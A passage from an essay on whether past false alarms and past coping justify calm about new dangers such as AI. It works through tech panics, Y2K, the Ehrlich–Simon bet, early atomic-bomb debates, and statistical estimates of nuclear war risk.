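In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, Grady and Castro describe a similar cycle and conclude that governments should hold off on new rules for AI systems that produce text, images and music. In their version, the public gets used to the technology and the fears prove exaggerated. But they illustrate the cycle with printed books, recorded sound and film, and its last stage depends on the feared disaster never arriving, so the cycle would not fit a technology that deserved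 the alarm.

Orben's account supports only the weaker conclusion that earlier worries faded. She writes that evidence did not settle them and that society moved on to the next technology. People may stop fearing something because they have learned that it is safe or because they have got used to it, and counting past panics doesn't show which happened. Orben also doesn't think the pattern is a reason to relax. In a later statement from the University of Cambridge, she said that current scientific methods cannot keep up with digital technology, and called for a better system before AI exposes society to further risks.

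### Warnings that people acted on

Some warnings look false because people acted on them. In 1974 chemists warned that the gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out, and the layer is now slowly recovering. Ozone depletion is among the 88 alleged false alarms because a book published in 1994 dismissed the danger, but Hansen and Tickner classed it as a real risk.

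Bacon is a less famous example. Producers add nitrites to cured meat to prevent botulism, but in the 1970s scientists found that nitrites can form compounds that cause cancer. American regulators decided against a ban, but in 1978 they required producers to use less nitrite and to add a form of vitamin C, or a similar chemical, which blocks the reaction. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon was free of detectable amounts of the compounds. Twenty years later the American Council on Science and Health included nitrites in its list of unfounded scares.

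The Millennium Bug is harder to classify. George Pitcher regards it as a disaster averted, but the European Environment Agency considered it a possible false alarm for future study, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. The fault was real, since an uncorrected program could calculate in 2000 that someone born in 1960 was minus 60 years old. Programmers had been correcting such faults for years before the public noticed.

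Sceptics point out that countries such as Italy spent far less on Y2K repairs and also had few serious failures. Defenders of the repairs answer that those countries relied less on computers and received corrected software from foreign suppliers. Both sides may be partly right. The warning that many programs would fail without repairs was sound, but the warning that aircraft would fall from the sky might have proved false even if nobody had repaired anything.

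A tally of past warnings should count a warning as true if the danger was real but people averted it. Anyone whose prediction failed can claim that the warning prevented the harm, so the claim needs independent evidence. Scientists measured the ozone layer getting thinner, and inspectors could test bacon. Evidence about the Millennium Bug would have to come from comparable systems that nobody repaired.

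### Famine and the price of metals

Some forecasts prove wrong even if we allow generously for harm that was averted. In *The Population Bomb*, published in 1968, the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. That decade had terrible famines, but nothing on that scale, and food production went on to grow faster than population. Ehrlich could not say that his warning had prevented the disaster, because he had written that it was already too late for any programme to prevent a large rise in the death rate, and plant breeders had begun developing more productive wheat long before his book appeared.

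The economist Julian Simon thought Ehrlich misunderstood scarcity. When a material runs short, its price rises, which gives people a reason to find more of it, use less or switch to something else. In 1980 the two men bet on the prices of five metals. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. Simon would pay the difference if the total price, adjusted for inflation, was higher in 1990, and Ehrlich would pay it if the total was lower. The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but all five metals became cheaper after inflation. Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

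The wager is weaker evidence about scarcity than its fame suggests. Economists who later reran the bet over other ten-year periods since 1900 found that Ehrlich would have won more than half of them. The bet was also about metal prices, which have little to do with famine or the loss of species. But it was an unusually good way to score a forecast, because both men agreed in advance on what would count as being wrong.

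Most forecasts are easy to score unfairly. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the famine predictions among past panics that it says were all wrong. It also lists a 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions of people, and counts it as a failure because Covid-19 killed 7 million in three years. That figure covers only reported deaths. The World Health Organization estimated that about 15 million deaths were linked to the pandemic in its first two years. The forecaster was probably wrong about the number, but anyone who ignored the warning in 2019 would have been badly prepared for 2020.

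### What a long run of failures shows

People who cite Ehrlich can make a better argument than the one about coffee by pointing to a long run of failed predictions. That record is evidence about how often such dangers are real, so it should lower the probability we assign to a danger before considering the new warning. The warning itself is separate evidence, and it should not make the technology seem safer than it did before.

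Suppose someone thinks that either one in five or one in fifty warnings of global catastrophe comes true, and considers the two rates equally likely. They should then give a new warning an 11 per cent chance of coming true. They check ten past warnings, chosen without regard to whether they came true, and find that all ten were false. This would happen about 11 per cent of the time if the rate were one in five, but 82 per cent of the time if it were one in fifty. Their estimate for the next warning should therefore fall to about 4 per cent. If they had taken the ten from a list of false alarms, all ten would have been false whichever rate was correct, so their estimate should have stayed at 11 per cent.

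So the strength of the reply depends on which failures someone counts and how they found them. Failed famine forecasts are good evidence against another forecast made by the same method. They are weaker evidence against a warning about a new chemical, and Mazur's count suggests that warnings about chemicals and drugs don't have a long record of failure.

Every prediction of human extinction has failed so far, but this was guaranteed, since nobody would be left to record a correct one. There may also be fewer serious predictions of extinction than people assume. The investor Sarah Guo has said that people once thought trains and electricity would end the world, but the best-known fears about them were much smaller. Victorian doctors worried that the motion of trains could drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers in 1889 were horrified when overhead wires electrocuted a repairman in public view.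 A closer match is the fear in 2008 that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The physicists who examined that idea rejected it, whereas many AI researchers take the danger from AI seriously.

The run of failures may also be evidence about the people who issue warnings. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) argues that so many people have expected technology to destroy civilisation, and their ideas have spread in such similar ways, that a common pattern is probably at work. It treats this separately from whether any particular prediction is plausible. If people predict an apocalypse whatever the facts are, they are as likely to warn about a safe technology as a dangerous one. In the example with 2,000 technologies, an ordinary warning would then leave the risk at 5 per cent.

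Comparing past warnings that were true with those that were false can help in judging a new one. Collins and Collins do this in a video reply to Alexander, and suggest that legitimate concerns tend to come with solutions that people can act on. This seems a better guide to which warnings are useful than to which are true, since a doctor can correctly diagnose a disease that nobody knows how to treat.

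Past false alarms can also be one consideration among several. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, assess a model in which people rely on AI so heavily that they stop adding to shared knowledge. They cite the long history of similar alarms as one of five criticisms of the model. Another is that the model's result depends on how much effort people stop making when AI improves, which nobody has measured. They conclude that the danger is credible but catastrophe is not guaranteed.

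A good warning can still matter when the prior is lower. If a long record of false alarms convinced someone that only 1 per cent of new technologies are dangerous, rather than 5, the builders' warning in the earlier example would raise their estimate of the risk to about 9 per cent.

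## Was the atomic bomb only a larger bomb?

American B-29 bombers dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and on Nagasaki three days later. Within months, some military men were arguing that the new weapon differed from ordinary bombs only in the amount of damage it did. Most of the figures they cited were right, but their argument also depended on an unstated premise that an attacker with atomic bombs would do about as much damage as attackers had done before.

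### Two hundred bombers

Alexander de Seversky, a Russian-born pilot and aircraft designer who had written a best-selling book on air power, toured Hiroshima and Nagasaki for the American Secretary of War in the autumn of 1945. Time summed up his remarks to reporters in Tokyo as a claim that the atomic bomb was "just another bomb". He said two hundred B-29s with ordinary bombs could have done the same damage. Graham (1945) reported in *De Seversky Claims Power Of Bombs Overemphasized* that on his way home he warned Americans not to "atomize our minds with wild theories".

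De Seversky later described what he had seen at Hiroshima in *Air Power* (de Seversky, 1950). Newspapers had led him to expect a bare patch where the heat had vaporised everything, but from the air the city looked like the other burned-out Japanese cities he had flown over. Concrete buildings still stood within a few blocks of the point beneath the explosion, some with their flagpoles in place. He concluded that most victims died when old wooden houses with heavy tile roofs collapsed on them and then caught fire.

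His figure of 200 bombers caused an outcry. A group of professors at the University of Chicago derided it, and a general who had helped to direct the atomic attacks put the number at 730. But the official investigation came out close to de Seversky. In 1946 the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki* estimated that it would have taken 210 B-29s to match the attack on Hiroshima and 120 to match the one on Nagasaki. The investigators also compared the two attacks with the firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 and with the average raid on a Japanese city:

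| Attack | Planes | Bombs | Area destroyed (square miles) | Killed or missing | Deaths per square mile destroyed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hiroshima | 1 | 1 atomic | 4.7 | 70,000–80,000 | 15,000 |
| Nagasaki | 1 | 1 atomic | 1.8 | 35,000–40,000 | 20,000 |
| Tokyo, 9 March | 279 | 1,667 tons | 15.8 | 83,600 | 5,300 |
| Average of 93 raids | 173 | 1,129 tons | 1.8 | 1,850 | 1,000 |

Later estimates of the deaths are higher, at about 140,000 in Hiroshima by the end of 1945 and about 100,000 in Tokyo. On either set of figures, bombers had already killed people on roughly the scale of Hiroshima in a single night. So the argument from past harms was right that the mass killing of civilians from the air was not new.

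De Seversky's comparison works better for buildings than for people. To match the deaths at Hiroshima, the Survey's investigators had to add 500 tons of fragmentation bombs, which are designed to kill people rather than destroy buildings, bringing their total to 2,100 tons. On the night of 13 April 1945, American bombers dropped almost exactly that weight of incendiary and high-explosive bombs on Tokyo. According to *Perdition*, a history of the raid, 327 B-29s burned out 11.4 square miles, more than twice the area destroyed at Hiroshima, and killed 2,459 people. A large force of bombers could destroy as much of a city as an atomic bomb did, but it seldom killed nearly as many people.

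De Seversky also went well beyond his evidence. Time reported his view that an atomic bomb would have done no more damage in an American city of steel and concrete than a ten-ton bomb of ordinary explosive. But American cities also had many brick buildings, and at Nagasaki the blast caused structural damage to brick buildings out to an average of 6,000 feet. The Survey's investigators calculated that a ten-ton bomb would do this out to 400 feet. The atomic bomb therefore reached 15 times as far and covered 225 times the area.

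### Why 20,000 tons did not do 20,000 times the damage

People at the time usually said that an atomic bomb had the energy of 20,000 tons of TNT, although later estimates put the Hiroshima bomb nearer 15,000. About 2,000 tons of ordinary bombs could do the same damage, because one large explosion wastes most of its energy.

Blast spreads in every direction, so its energy has to fill a volume. A sphere with twice the radius has eight times the volume, and it therefore takes about eight times the energy to produce the same pressure twice as far away. In other words, the radius of destruction grows with the cube root of the energy. But a city is spread over the ground, and the area inside a circle grows with the square of its radius. Compared with a one-ton bomb, a bomb of W tons has:

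- a radius of destruction W^(1/3) times as large
- an area of destruction W^(2/3) times as large

A 20,000-ton bomb has about 27 times the blast radius of a one-ton bomb, so it covers about 740 times the area, not 20,000 times. Much of the remaining energy goes into the air above the city, and some goes into destroying buildings near the centre that a far weaker blast would have knocked down.

De Seversky cited a similar figure from the American delegation to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, which had compared one atomic bomb to 167 of the largest ordinary bombs. Those 167 bombs together would have contained about 835 tons of TNT.

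The cube-root rule is only approximate, and it somewhat understates the damage in Japan. According to measurements in *The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki*, a one-ton bomb damaged brick buildings out to 110 feet. The Nagasaki bomb damaged them about 55 times as far away, over about 3,000 times the area. One reason the damage exceeded the rule's prediction is that the atomic blast lasted much longer. An ordinary bomb tended to punch a hole in a wall, whereas the atomic blast kept pushing until the building leaned or fell over. Even so, multiplying the damage of a one-ton bomb by 20,000 would greatly overestimate the damage at Nagasaki.

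Sceptics were also right that several other claims were exaggerated. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey stated in its summary report that the bombs had vaporised nothing and that plants were already growing again beneath where they had exploded. Trains were running through Hiroshima two days after the attack. The large factories on the edge of the city, which accounted for 74 per cent of its industrial production, could have returned to nearly normal output within 30 days.

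### Would atomic bombs win a war?

William Hessler, a former naval officer, compared the atomic bomb to earlier weapons that had been overrated. In *The A-Bomb Won't Do What You Think!*, an article for Collier's magazine, Hessler (1949) wrote that everything people were saying about the bomb "has been said, in years past, of other weapons". He imagined a mathematician in 1914 calculating how many people a machine gun could kill. The answer would have been far too high, because most bullets fired in a war don't hit anybody.

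This is a good reason to distrust a calculation of what a weapon could do under perfect conditions. But the machine gun is an awkward example for Hessler, because it shows that a weapon can fall far short of such calculations and still make earlier experience a poor guide. Although most of its bullets missed, it made attacks across open ground so deadly that armies had to change how they fought.

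Hessler's more specific objection was that comparisons between Hiroshima and Tokyo did not account for the lack of warning in Hiroshima. About 300 bombers had killed roughly as many people in Tokyo as one had killed in Hiroshima. Since Tokyo was perhaps four times as densely populated, one atomic bomber seemed to equal 1,200 ordinary ones. But only a few hundred people in Hiroshima were in shelters that could have held 100,000, and Hessler thought that a warned population might have suffered less than half the losses.

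He disputed the belief that the bomb guaranteed a quick victory, but he still considered it a danger to Americans. He thought that atomic war would hurt the United States more than the Soviet Union, because about 18 per cent of Americans lived in cities of at least half a million people, compared with 7 per cent of the Soviet population. A week after his article appeared, Americans learned that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb.

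The British physicist P. M. S. Blackett, who won the Nobel Prize in 1948, tried to calculate how many bombs a victory would take. His book *Fear, War, and the Bomb* drew on the bombing of Germany, and Torrey (1949), in *Letter on Blackett's Book*, quotes the main steps:

1. The Allies dropped 1.3 million tons of ordinary bombs on Germany without a decisive result.
2. About 400 improved atomic bombs would cause the same material destruction.
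3. The number of bombs needed increases with the area and population of the country under attack.

Conclusion: a war between the United States and the Soviet Union would take thousands of atomic bombs to decide.

The exchange rate in the second step works out at 3,250 tons of ordinary bombs for each improved atomic bomb, which is reasonable. According to Fowler (1949), in *P.M.S. Blackett*, Blackett used 2,000 tons for the original type. That is close to the official estimate for Hiroshima.

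His critics objected more to the other two steps. Volta Torrey, who had helped write the official reports that Blackett relied on, pointed out that those reports described Allied air power as decisive in Europe. Ten plants made 80 per cent of Germany's aviation fuel. After the Allies began to bomb such plants in May 1944, the German air force's monthly fuel use fell from 195,000 tons to 41,000 by November. If a few well-chosen targets mattered that much, most of the 1.3 million tons of bombs may have been unnecessary, and the total is a poor measure of what it takes to defeat a country.

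Torrey also doubted that a larger country needs proportionally more bombs. It takes a more powerful bullet to kill an elephant than a mouse, he wrote, but the elephant still has only one heart. The journalist William Laurence had counted Soviet targets instead of scaling up from Germany. He estimated 50 bombs, one for each of 40 cities and ten more for the larger cities and the oil fields. Torrey didn't claim to know which estimate was right, since that depended on how the Soviet economy was organised.

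Speed was another problem. The bombing of Germany went on for years, and the Germans could repair or move factories between raids, but an air force could drop 400 atomic bombs in a few days. Blackett assumed this faster pace would make little difference, and other reviewers had already challenged him on it. Fowler, a physicist who thought the book deserved a fair hearing, found it hard to believe that atomic bombing would not be "incredibly more effective".

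Some critics, including Ridenour (1949), accused Blackett of letting his political sympathies warp his reasoning. That may have been true, but it does not help anyone decide how many bombs a war would take.

Philip Morrison, a physicist who had worked on the bomb and visited Hiroshima, agreed with Blackett's main claim. In *Blackett's Analysis of the Issues*, Morrison (1949) wrote that even a thousand bombs would not decide a major war by themselves. But he explained that scientists who warned there was no defence had meant no defence for people's homes and lives, and that this warning was still true. A country might lose a hundred cities and keep fighting. Its government could then say that atomic bombs had not been decisive, even though people in those cities had lost their homes or their lives.

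Blackett's conclusion also depended on how many bombs existed. The need for thousands of bombs was reassuring in 1949, when the United States had a few hundred at most, but by the mid-1960s it had more than 30,000.

### Five hundred Hiroshimas

Bernard Brodie, a political scientist at Yale, had answered the comparison with ordinary bombers in February 1946, in a draft of *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946). He explained the cube-root rule himself, and he knew that Army Air Forces officers were trying to "deflate" the bomb by saying that two days of routine bombing could have destroyed Hiroshima. "Undoubtedly so," he wrote, but if the 500 or more bombers needed for that job had carried atomic bombs, they could have destroyed 500 or more Hiroshimas in the same time.

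Brodie and the officers were using the same ratio. The officers asked how many planes a given amount of destruction would take, while Brodie asked how much a given number of planes could destroy. If a new loom let one weaver do the work of 500, a mill owner could dismiss 499 weavers and make as much cloth as before, or keep them all and make 500 times as much. Similarly, if one bomber could do the work of 500, a country fighting for its survival would have little reason to leave the other 499 unused.

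The Chicago professors made the same reply to de Seversky, using his figure of 200. De Seversky answered that they were assuming laboratory conditions, because all 200 cities would have to be as flimsy as Hiroshima and the bombers would have to reach them unopposed. He estimated that an enemy might have to send 150 bombs to land ten or fifteen on New York, which he thought would put the city out of action.

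These are fair objections to the figure of 200 cities, but they barely support his claim that the bomb was merely another explosive. He had said that one atomic bomb did as much damage as 200 bombers. If the same share of planes got through, an enemy using ordinary bombs would have to send about 30,000 planes to do the damage that 150 could do with atomic bombs. Good defences raise both numbers but don't change the ratio.

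De Seversky also thought that atomic bombs might be too expensive to risk on planes that an enemy could shoot down. Brodie had considered this objection and cited an estimate by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, that the cost should easily fall to about a million dollars each. That was less than the price of two B-17 bombers, and the United States had lost many of those. The money it spent on the war would have bought 200,000 or 300,000 atomic bombs at that price. In early 1946, however, the country had only a handful, so the danger Brodie described, of 500 Hiroshimas, was still some years away.

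The atomic bomb also let existing planes attack from much further away. A bomber with ordinary bombs had to carry enough of them to make the trip worthwhile, along with enough fuel to come home. Brodie calculated that such a plane, if it could fly 6,000 miles without stopping, could usefully bomb targets less than 1,500 miles away. But a single atomic bomb was worth a trip of any length, and an air force willing to sacrifice the plane and its crew could send them one way. In November 1945 a B-29 flew nearly 8,200 miles without stopping, from Guam to Washington. With atomic bombs, the United States and the Soviet Union could use existing bombers to attack each other's cities, which distance had previously protected.

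### Does every weapon meet its counter?

Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the American fleet in the Pacific, made the argument from past coping in a speech on 5 October 1945. He said that people had always devised a counter-weapon or a defence against each new weapon. President Truman made the same argument to Congress later that month, saying that every new weapon "will eventually bring some counter-defense against it".

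Many examples supported their view. After explosive shells made wooden warships vulnerable, navies covered their ships with iron. Submarines led to underwater listening devices and depth charges, and bombers led to fighter planes and anti-aircraft guns. Brodie listed these cases and admitted that a casual reading of military history encourages Nimitz's conclusion.

He then argued that this history was wrong, because most of these defences had only reduced the harm. After five centuries of firearms, soldiers still had no armour that reliably stopped bullets. After the First World War, the British thought they had a complete answer to the submarine, but in the next war German submarines only slightly better than the old ones sank more than 23 million tons of shipping. Nobody had found a useful defence against the V-2, the German rocket that fell on London in 1944 and 1945. People had come to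 call a defence an "answer" when it only made a weapon less effective.

Brodie also argued that a defence good enough against earlier weapons would not be good enough against the atomic bomb. His best example was the V-1, a small pilotless aircraft that carried nearly a ton of explosive. In the summer of 1944 the Germans launched thousands of them at London, and the British defended the city with fighters, guns and balloons. On their best day, 28 August, they shot down 97 of the 101 V-1s that approached England, and the other four reached London.

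Over eighty days in 1944, about 2,300 V-1 flying bombs hit London, and the city kept working. By the standards of the time, its defence was a triumph. On 28 August, only four V-1s reached the city. But if those four had carried atomic bombs, Bernard Brodie wrote, "London survivors would not have considered the record good."

The defenders had stopped 96 per cent of the 101 V-1s. Even with a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one, independently of the others, there would have been a 64 per cent chance that at least one got through. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping them all, the defenders would have needed about a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping each one.

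The same change affects defences against bombers. Brodie used a rough rule from the war that about 90 per cent of planes had to return from each raid for a bombing campaign to be worthwhile. If defenders shoot down one plane in ten on every raid and the attacker cannot replace them, only about 35 of every 100 planes remain after ten raids. Defenders could win slowly this way, provided that their cities could survive the bombs dropped by the planes they missed. If the planes carry atomic bombs, the nine out of ten that get through on the first raid may each destroy a city.

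Brodie wrote that past experience of eventual adjustment "might just as well be thrown out the window", but he studied the past himself to learn why earlier defences had succeeded. He found that they depended on a city's ability to absorb whatever got through. Atomic bombs removed that ability, so past successes were not good evidence that the next defence would succeed. He still thought that a country with fighters, dispersed industries and other precautions would be better off than one without them, though open to terrible destruction. Nobody has since built a defence that could be relied on to stop every missile in a large nuclear attack.

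### Stimson's two descriptions

Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War who oversaw the atomic project, described the bomb both as entirely new and as one more weapon. In April 1945 he warned Truman that it might one day allow a small nation to conquer a much larger one within days, and that modern civilisation might be completely destroyed. In May he told the committee advising on the bomb's use that it was more than a new weapon, calling it "a revolutionary change in the relations in the universe", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014). He feared it might become "a Frankenstein which would eat us up".

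Two years later, when critics were questioning the decision to bomb Japan, Stimson (1947) defended it in *Why We Used the Atomic Bomb*. He wrote that during the war officials had seen the bomb as an enormously powerful explosive, but one "as legitimate as any other" in use at the time, and that he had never heard the President or any other responsible member of the government suggest not using it.

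The two descriptions do not quite contradict each other. Stimson was thinking about the future of the world when he spoke of a revolutionary change, and about the war with Japan when he called the bomb legitimate. His article includes the warning he gave to Truman. But if the first use of a weapon may begin a revolutionary change, the consequences of using it include its effects on later wars, which a comparison with existing explosives leaves out.

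### A thousand times more powerful

By 1950 American scientists were working on the hydrogen bomb, which people expected to be about a thousand times as powerful as the atomic bomb. Some feared it might set off a reaction that would consume the oceans. In *The Hydrogen Bomb* (Engineering and Science Monthly, 1950), the physicist Robert Bacher complained that many of the possibilities under discussion were too improbable to deserve serious attention.

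De Seversky used the cube-root rule to calm these fears. He said that a bomb a thousand times as powerful would have a radius of destruction only ten times as large. He was right about the blast, and he admitted that this was "scarcely a pleasant prospect". But ten times the radius means a hundred times the area. The Hiroshima bomb destroyed 4.7 square miles, so a bomb a thousand times as powerful would destroy about 470. That is more than the 365 square miles that Brodie gave as the area of New York City, and he had thought it would take about ten atomic bombs to wreck the city.

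The rule also applies only to blast. Heat travels outward in straight lines and spreads over the surface of a growing sphere, rather than filling its volume. In perfectly clear air, the distance at which it can burn someone therefore grows with the square root of the explosion's energy, faster than the cube root. Haze and dust reduce the difference.

Radioactive fallout is material from the bomb, and often from the ground beneath it, that drifts downwind and settles. The amount of radioactive material is roughly proportional to the energy that comes from splitting atoms. In March 1954, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb with about a thousand times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. Its fallout dangerously contaminated about 7,000 square miles and reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat some 80 miles away.

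This surprised even people who had rejected the comparison with ordinary bombs. Brodie wrote in 1946 that no change in the power of atomic bombs could matter as much as the difference between atomic and ordinary explosives. His reasoning made sense for cities, since a few of the early bombs could already destroy any city, but it did not account for a weapon that could kill people far from any target.

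### Small atomic weapons as ordinary arms

While engineers were building hydrogen bombs, which were larger than earlier nuclear weapons, they were also making atomic weapons small enough to use on a battlefield. These smaller weapons revived the argument from degree in a new form. If the smallest atomic weapons did little more damage than the largest ordinary ones, the argument went, a government might reasonably treat them as ordinary too.

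On 15 March 1955 John Foster Dulles, the American Secretary of State, suggested at a press conference that small atomic weapons might make the bombing of cities unnecessary. President Eisenhower supported him the next day. Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use atomic weapons against strictly military targets, and compared using them to using a bullet.

There was a practical reason for wanting this to be true. Dulles told his adviser Gerard Smith that he believed the country would find it very difficult to maintain both conventional and atomic forces. There was also a humane case for it, since a small weapon aimed at an airfield would kill far fewer people than a large one aimed at a city.

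Smith objected the same day Dulles spoke, and recorded the conversation in a memo, *Discussion with the Secretary* (Smith, 1955). Dulles had proposed using small atomic weapons to blast craters in airfields. Smith told him that even a small nuclear explosion at the surface would create some local fallout. Dulles replied that he had heard otherwise.

Hiroshima was a misleading precedent for fallout. Investigators found little lasting radioactivity there because the bomb had exploded high in the air. In 1946, *The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki* warned of an "ominous possibility" that an explosion at ground level would be different. To make a crater, an atomic bomb has to explode at or near the ground, where it throws up soil that then falls as radioactive dust. A conventional bomb can crater a runway without leaving any radioactivity.

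Smith also doubted that small weapons would replace large ones. He told Dulles the next day that the air force's existing plans, if they succeeded, would destroy most major Russian cities and cause tens of millions of casualties. He warned against believing that anyone could fight a nuclear war without tremendous destruction to civilians.

Senator Mike Mansfield made a similar case in public, calling the policy a "dangerous new doctrine" that might lead to national suicide, according to The Press' *Use of Atom Weapons* (1955). He doubted that even small atomic weapons were accurate enough to hit only military targets, and thought it wishful to expect an atomic war to stay limited. An officer choosing a bomb to use against an airfield might see only a small difference in explosive power between a conventional bomb and a small atomic one, but the enemy would have to decide whether to answer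 with nuclear weapons, perhaps larger ones.

Eisenhower kept making the comparison. Time reported that by 1957 he was calling the smaller atomic weapons "an almost routine part of our equipment nowadays", but neither he nor any later leader has used one in war.

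## Does the absence of nuclear war since 1945 show that new dangers can be managed?

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since the attack on Nagasaki on 9 August 1945. Many people who lived through the Cold War, the long rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, expected otherwise. Some people now cite those quiet decades to calm fears about newer dangers, which is an argument from past coping:

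1. Nuclear weapons threatened to destroy civilisation.
2. People have lived with them for 81 years without a nuclear war.
3. Hidden premise: whatever prevented nuclear war will also protect people from the new danger.

Conclusion: people will manage the new danger too.

A popular version appears in *The difference between climate change and the threat of nuclear war*, a post by ADSEI, an Australian organisation that teaches data science. At a talk on climate science, an audience member recalled growing up under the threat of a nuclear war that never came. They said people had stopped worrying about nuclear war and would soon see that climate change was nothing to be scared of either. ADSEI replies that nuclear war depended on somebody pushing a button, whereas the climate is already changing.

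This is a real difference, although emissions are human choices too. It matters most when everyone carries on as usual, because missiles then stay in their silos while power stations go on emitting carbon dioxide.

### John Mueller's case for calm

The political scientist John Mueller has made the fullest case for worrying less about nuclear weapons. In *Atomic Obsession* (Mueller, 2010) he argues that the major powers would have avoided a third world war even without the bomb. Their leaders remembered the Second World War, and the United States and the Soviet Union had both come out of it with about what they wanted. Soviet doctrine favoured revolution and subversion over direct attack, and both sides feared that any fight between them would escalate. Nuclear weapons made war more frightening, but Mueller compares this to the difference between jumping from a fifth-floor window and from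 a fiftieth-floor one, since anyone who enjoys life would avoid both.

He has good evidence for parts of this. Stalin knew what American factories could do, because they had supplied his army with 409,526 trucks. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, after the Soviet Union placed nuclear missiles in Cuba, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy about the two world wars he had lived through. Kennedy was thinking about how Europe had stumbled into war in 1914. In 1961 the strategist Thomas Schelling ran a war game for senior American officials, and no provocation he invented could get them to start a war.

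Mueller also thinks that fear of the bomb has done much harm. He cites an estimate that the United States spent $5.5 trillion to $10 trillion on nuclear weapons during the Cold War. He argues that wars and sanctions meant to stop other countries from getting the bomb have killed far more people than nuclear explosions have. The fear also did not rise and fall with the danger. American magazines published more than 400 articles a year on nuclear subjects in the early 1960s but only about 120 in 1967, although the arsenals had grown.

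His September 2026 essay adds a list of failed prophecies. Soon after the Second World War, the novelist H. G. Wells wrote that the end of "everything we call life" was close and that nobody could escape it. The diplomat Joseph Grew thought a war with the Soviet Union was "as certain as anything in this world". The historian Arnold Toynbee saw each war leading to a worse one. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was moving towards a nuclear war and he didn't believe anything could prevent it.

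These four were wrong, and nobody can say that people proved them wrong by heeding them, since Wells and Morgenthau had left no room for that. But some of the other warnings that Mueller collects were conditional. His preface reports that in 1960 a pundit called it a "certainty" that nuclear weapons would go off within ten years. A later chapter gives the full claim by the writer C. P. Snow, who said this would happen if the arms race continued and accelerated. The strategist Herman Kahn predicted a cataclysm unless people thought more seriously about strategy. A passenger who shouts that the car will hit a wall unless the driver brakes has not made a false prediction if the driver brakes. This defence helps Snow only a little, because the arms race did continue through the 1960s.

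Mueller complains that people who now give AI a 10 per cent chance of wiping out humanity within a decade are harder to prove wrong. If everyone is still alive in ten years, they can say that they were 90 per cent right. He has a point, since one outcome can't show whether a forecast of 10 per cent was reasonable. For the same reason, the absence of nuclear war since 1945 can't show that the risk was small.

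### What 81 quiet years can show

Suppose the chance of somebody using a nuclear weapon in war had been the same every year since 1945. The table gives, for four levels of annual risk, the chance of 81 years without any use and the chance of at least one use in the next fifty years if that risk continued.

| Risk per year | Chance of 81 quiet years | Chance of use in the next 50 years |
|---:|---:|---:|
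| 10% | 0.02% | 99% |
| 5% | 1.6% | 92% |
| 1% | 44% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 5% |

The decades without nuclear use since 1945 are strong evidence against a risk of 10 per cent a year, and against the prediction of a scientist, quoted by Mueller, who in 1974 expected a nuclear explosion to kill a lot of people every four or five years. But they do little to distinguish a risk of 1 per cent a year from one of 0.1 per cent, because neither would make that record surprising. Over the next fifty years, a 1 per cent annual risk would mean a 39 per cent chance of nuclear use, while a 0.1 per cent risk would mean a 5 per cent chance.

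Someone with no other evidence could apply Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of nuclear use in the next year at 1/(81 + 2), or about 1.2 per cent. The same rule puts the chance of getting through the next fifty years without nuclear use at 82/132, so the chance of at least one use is about 38 per cent. Counting months instead of years makes almost no difference to either figure.

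Other choices affect the estimates more. Laplace started by giving equal weight to every possible rate of disaster. Statisticians often give extra weight to very low and very high rates instead, which lowers the estimates to about 0.6 per cent for the next year and 21 per cent for fifty years. The count of 81 years also begins just after the only two nuclear attacks. Including 1945 as a year with nuclear use doubles Laplace's estimate for the next year to about 2.4 per cent.

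The risk of nuclear war also was not the same every year. One country had nuclear weapons in 1946, and nine have them now. A year with a crisis over Cuba was surely more dangerous than a year without one. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that existing AI systems could speed up escalation in a crisis and flood leaders with more information than they can handle. If they are right, many of the 81 years without nuclear war carried less risk than a year does now.

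Estimates of the risk based on other evidence vary. In 2008 Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, estimated the yearly risk of all-out nuclear war by breaking the path to it into steps. There had been one crisis on the scale of 1962 in about fifty years, which he treated as a 2 per cent chance each year. He then guessed that such a crisis had a 10 to 50 per cent chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon, and that this had a 10 to 50 per cent chance of leading to all-out war. Multiplying these gives between 0.02 and 0.5 per cent a year. The range is wide because the two guessed probabilities are judgements about something that has never happened.

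In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people by 2045. Their median estimate was 5 per cent. A group of forecasters with strong records on other questions estimated 1 per cent. Both figures are lower than the rule of succession gives for any nuclear use over the same period, as they should be, because a single small weapon could be used without killing nearly so many people. Mueller would probably give a still lower estimate, since he doubts that a major war was ever likely.

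### Records that nobody could read

Nobody could look back on a nuclear war that had killed everyone. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this makes the record of very destructive events too reassuring. They call the region of possible histories that would have left no observers the anthropic shadow.

In their simplest model, a catastrophe has probability P of happening in some past period, and people have probability Q of surviving it. People who are around afterwards have a PQ/(1 − P + PQ) chance of finding a catastrophe in their past.

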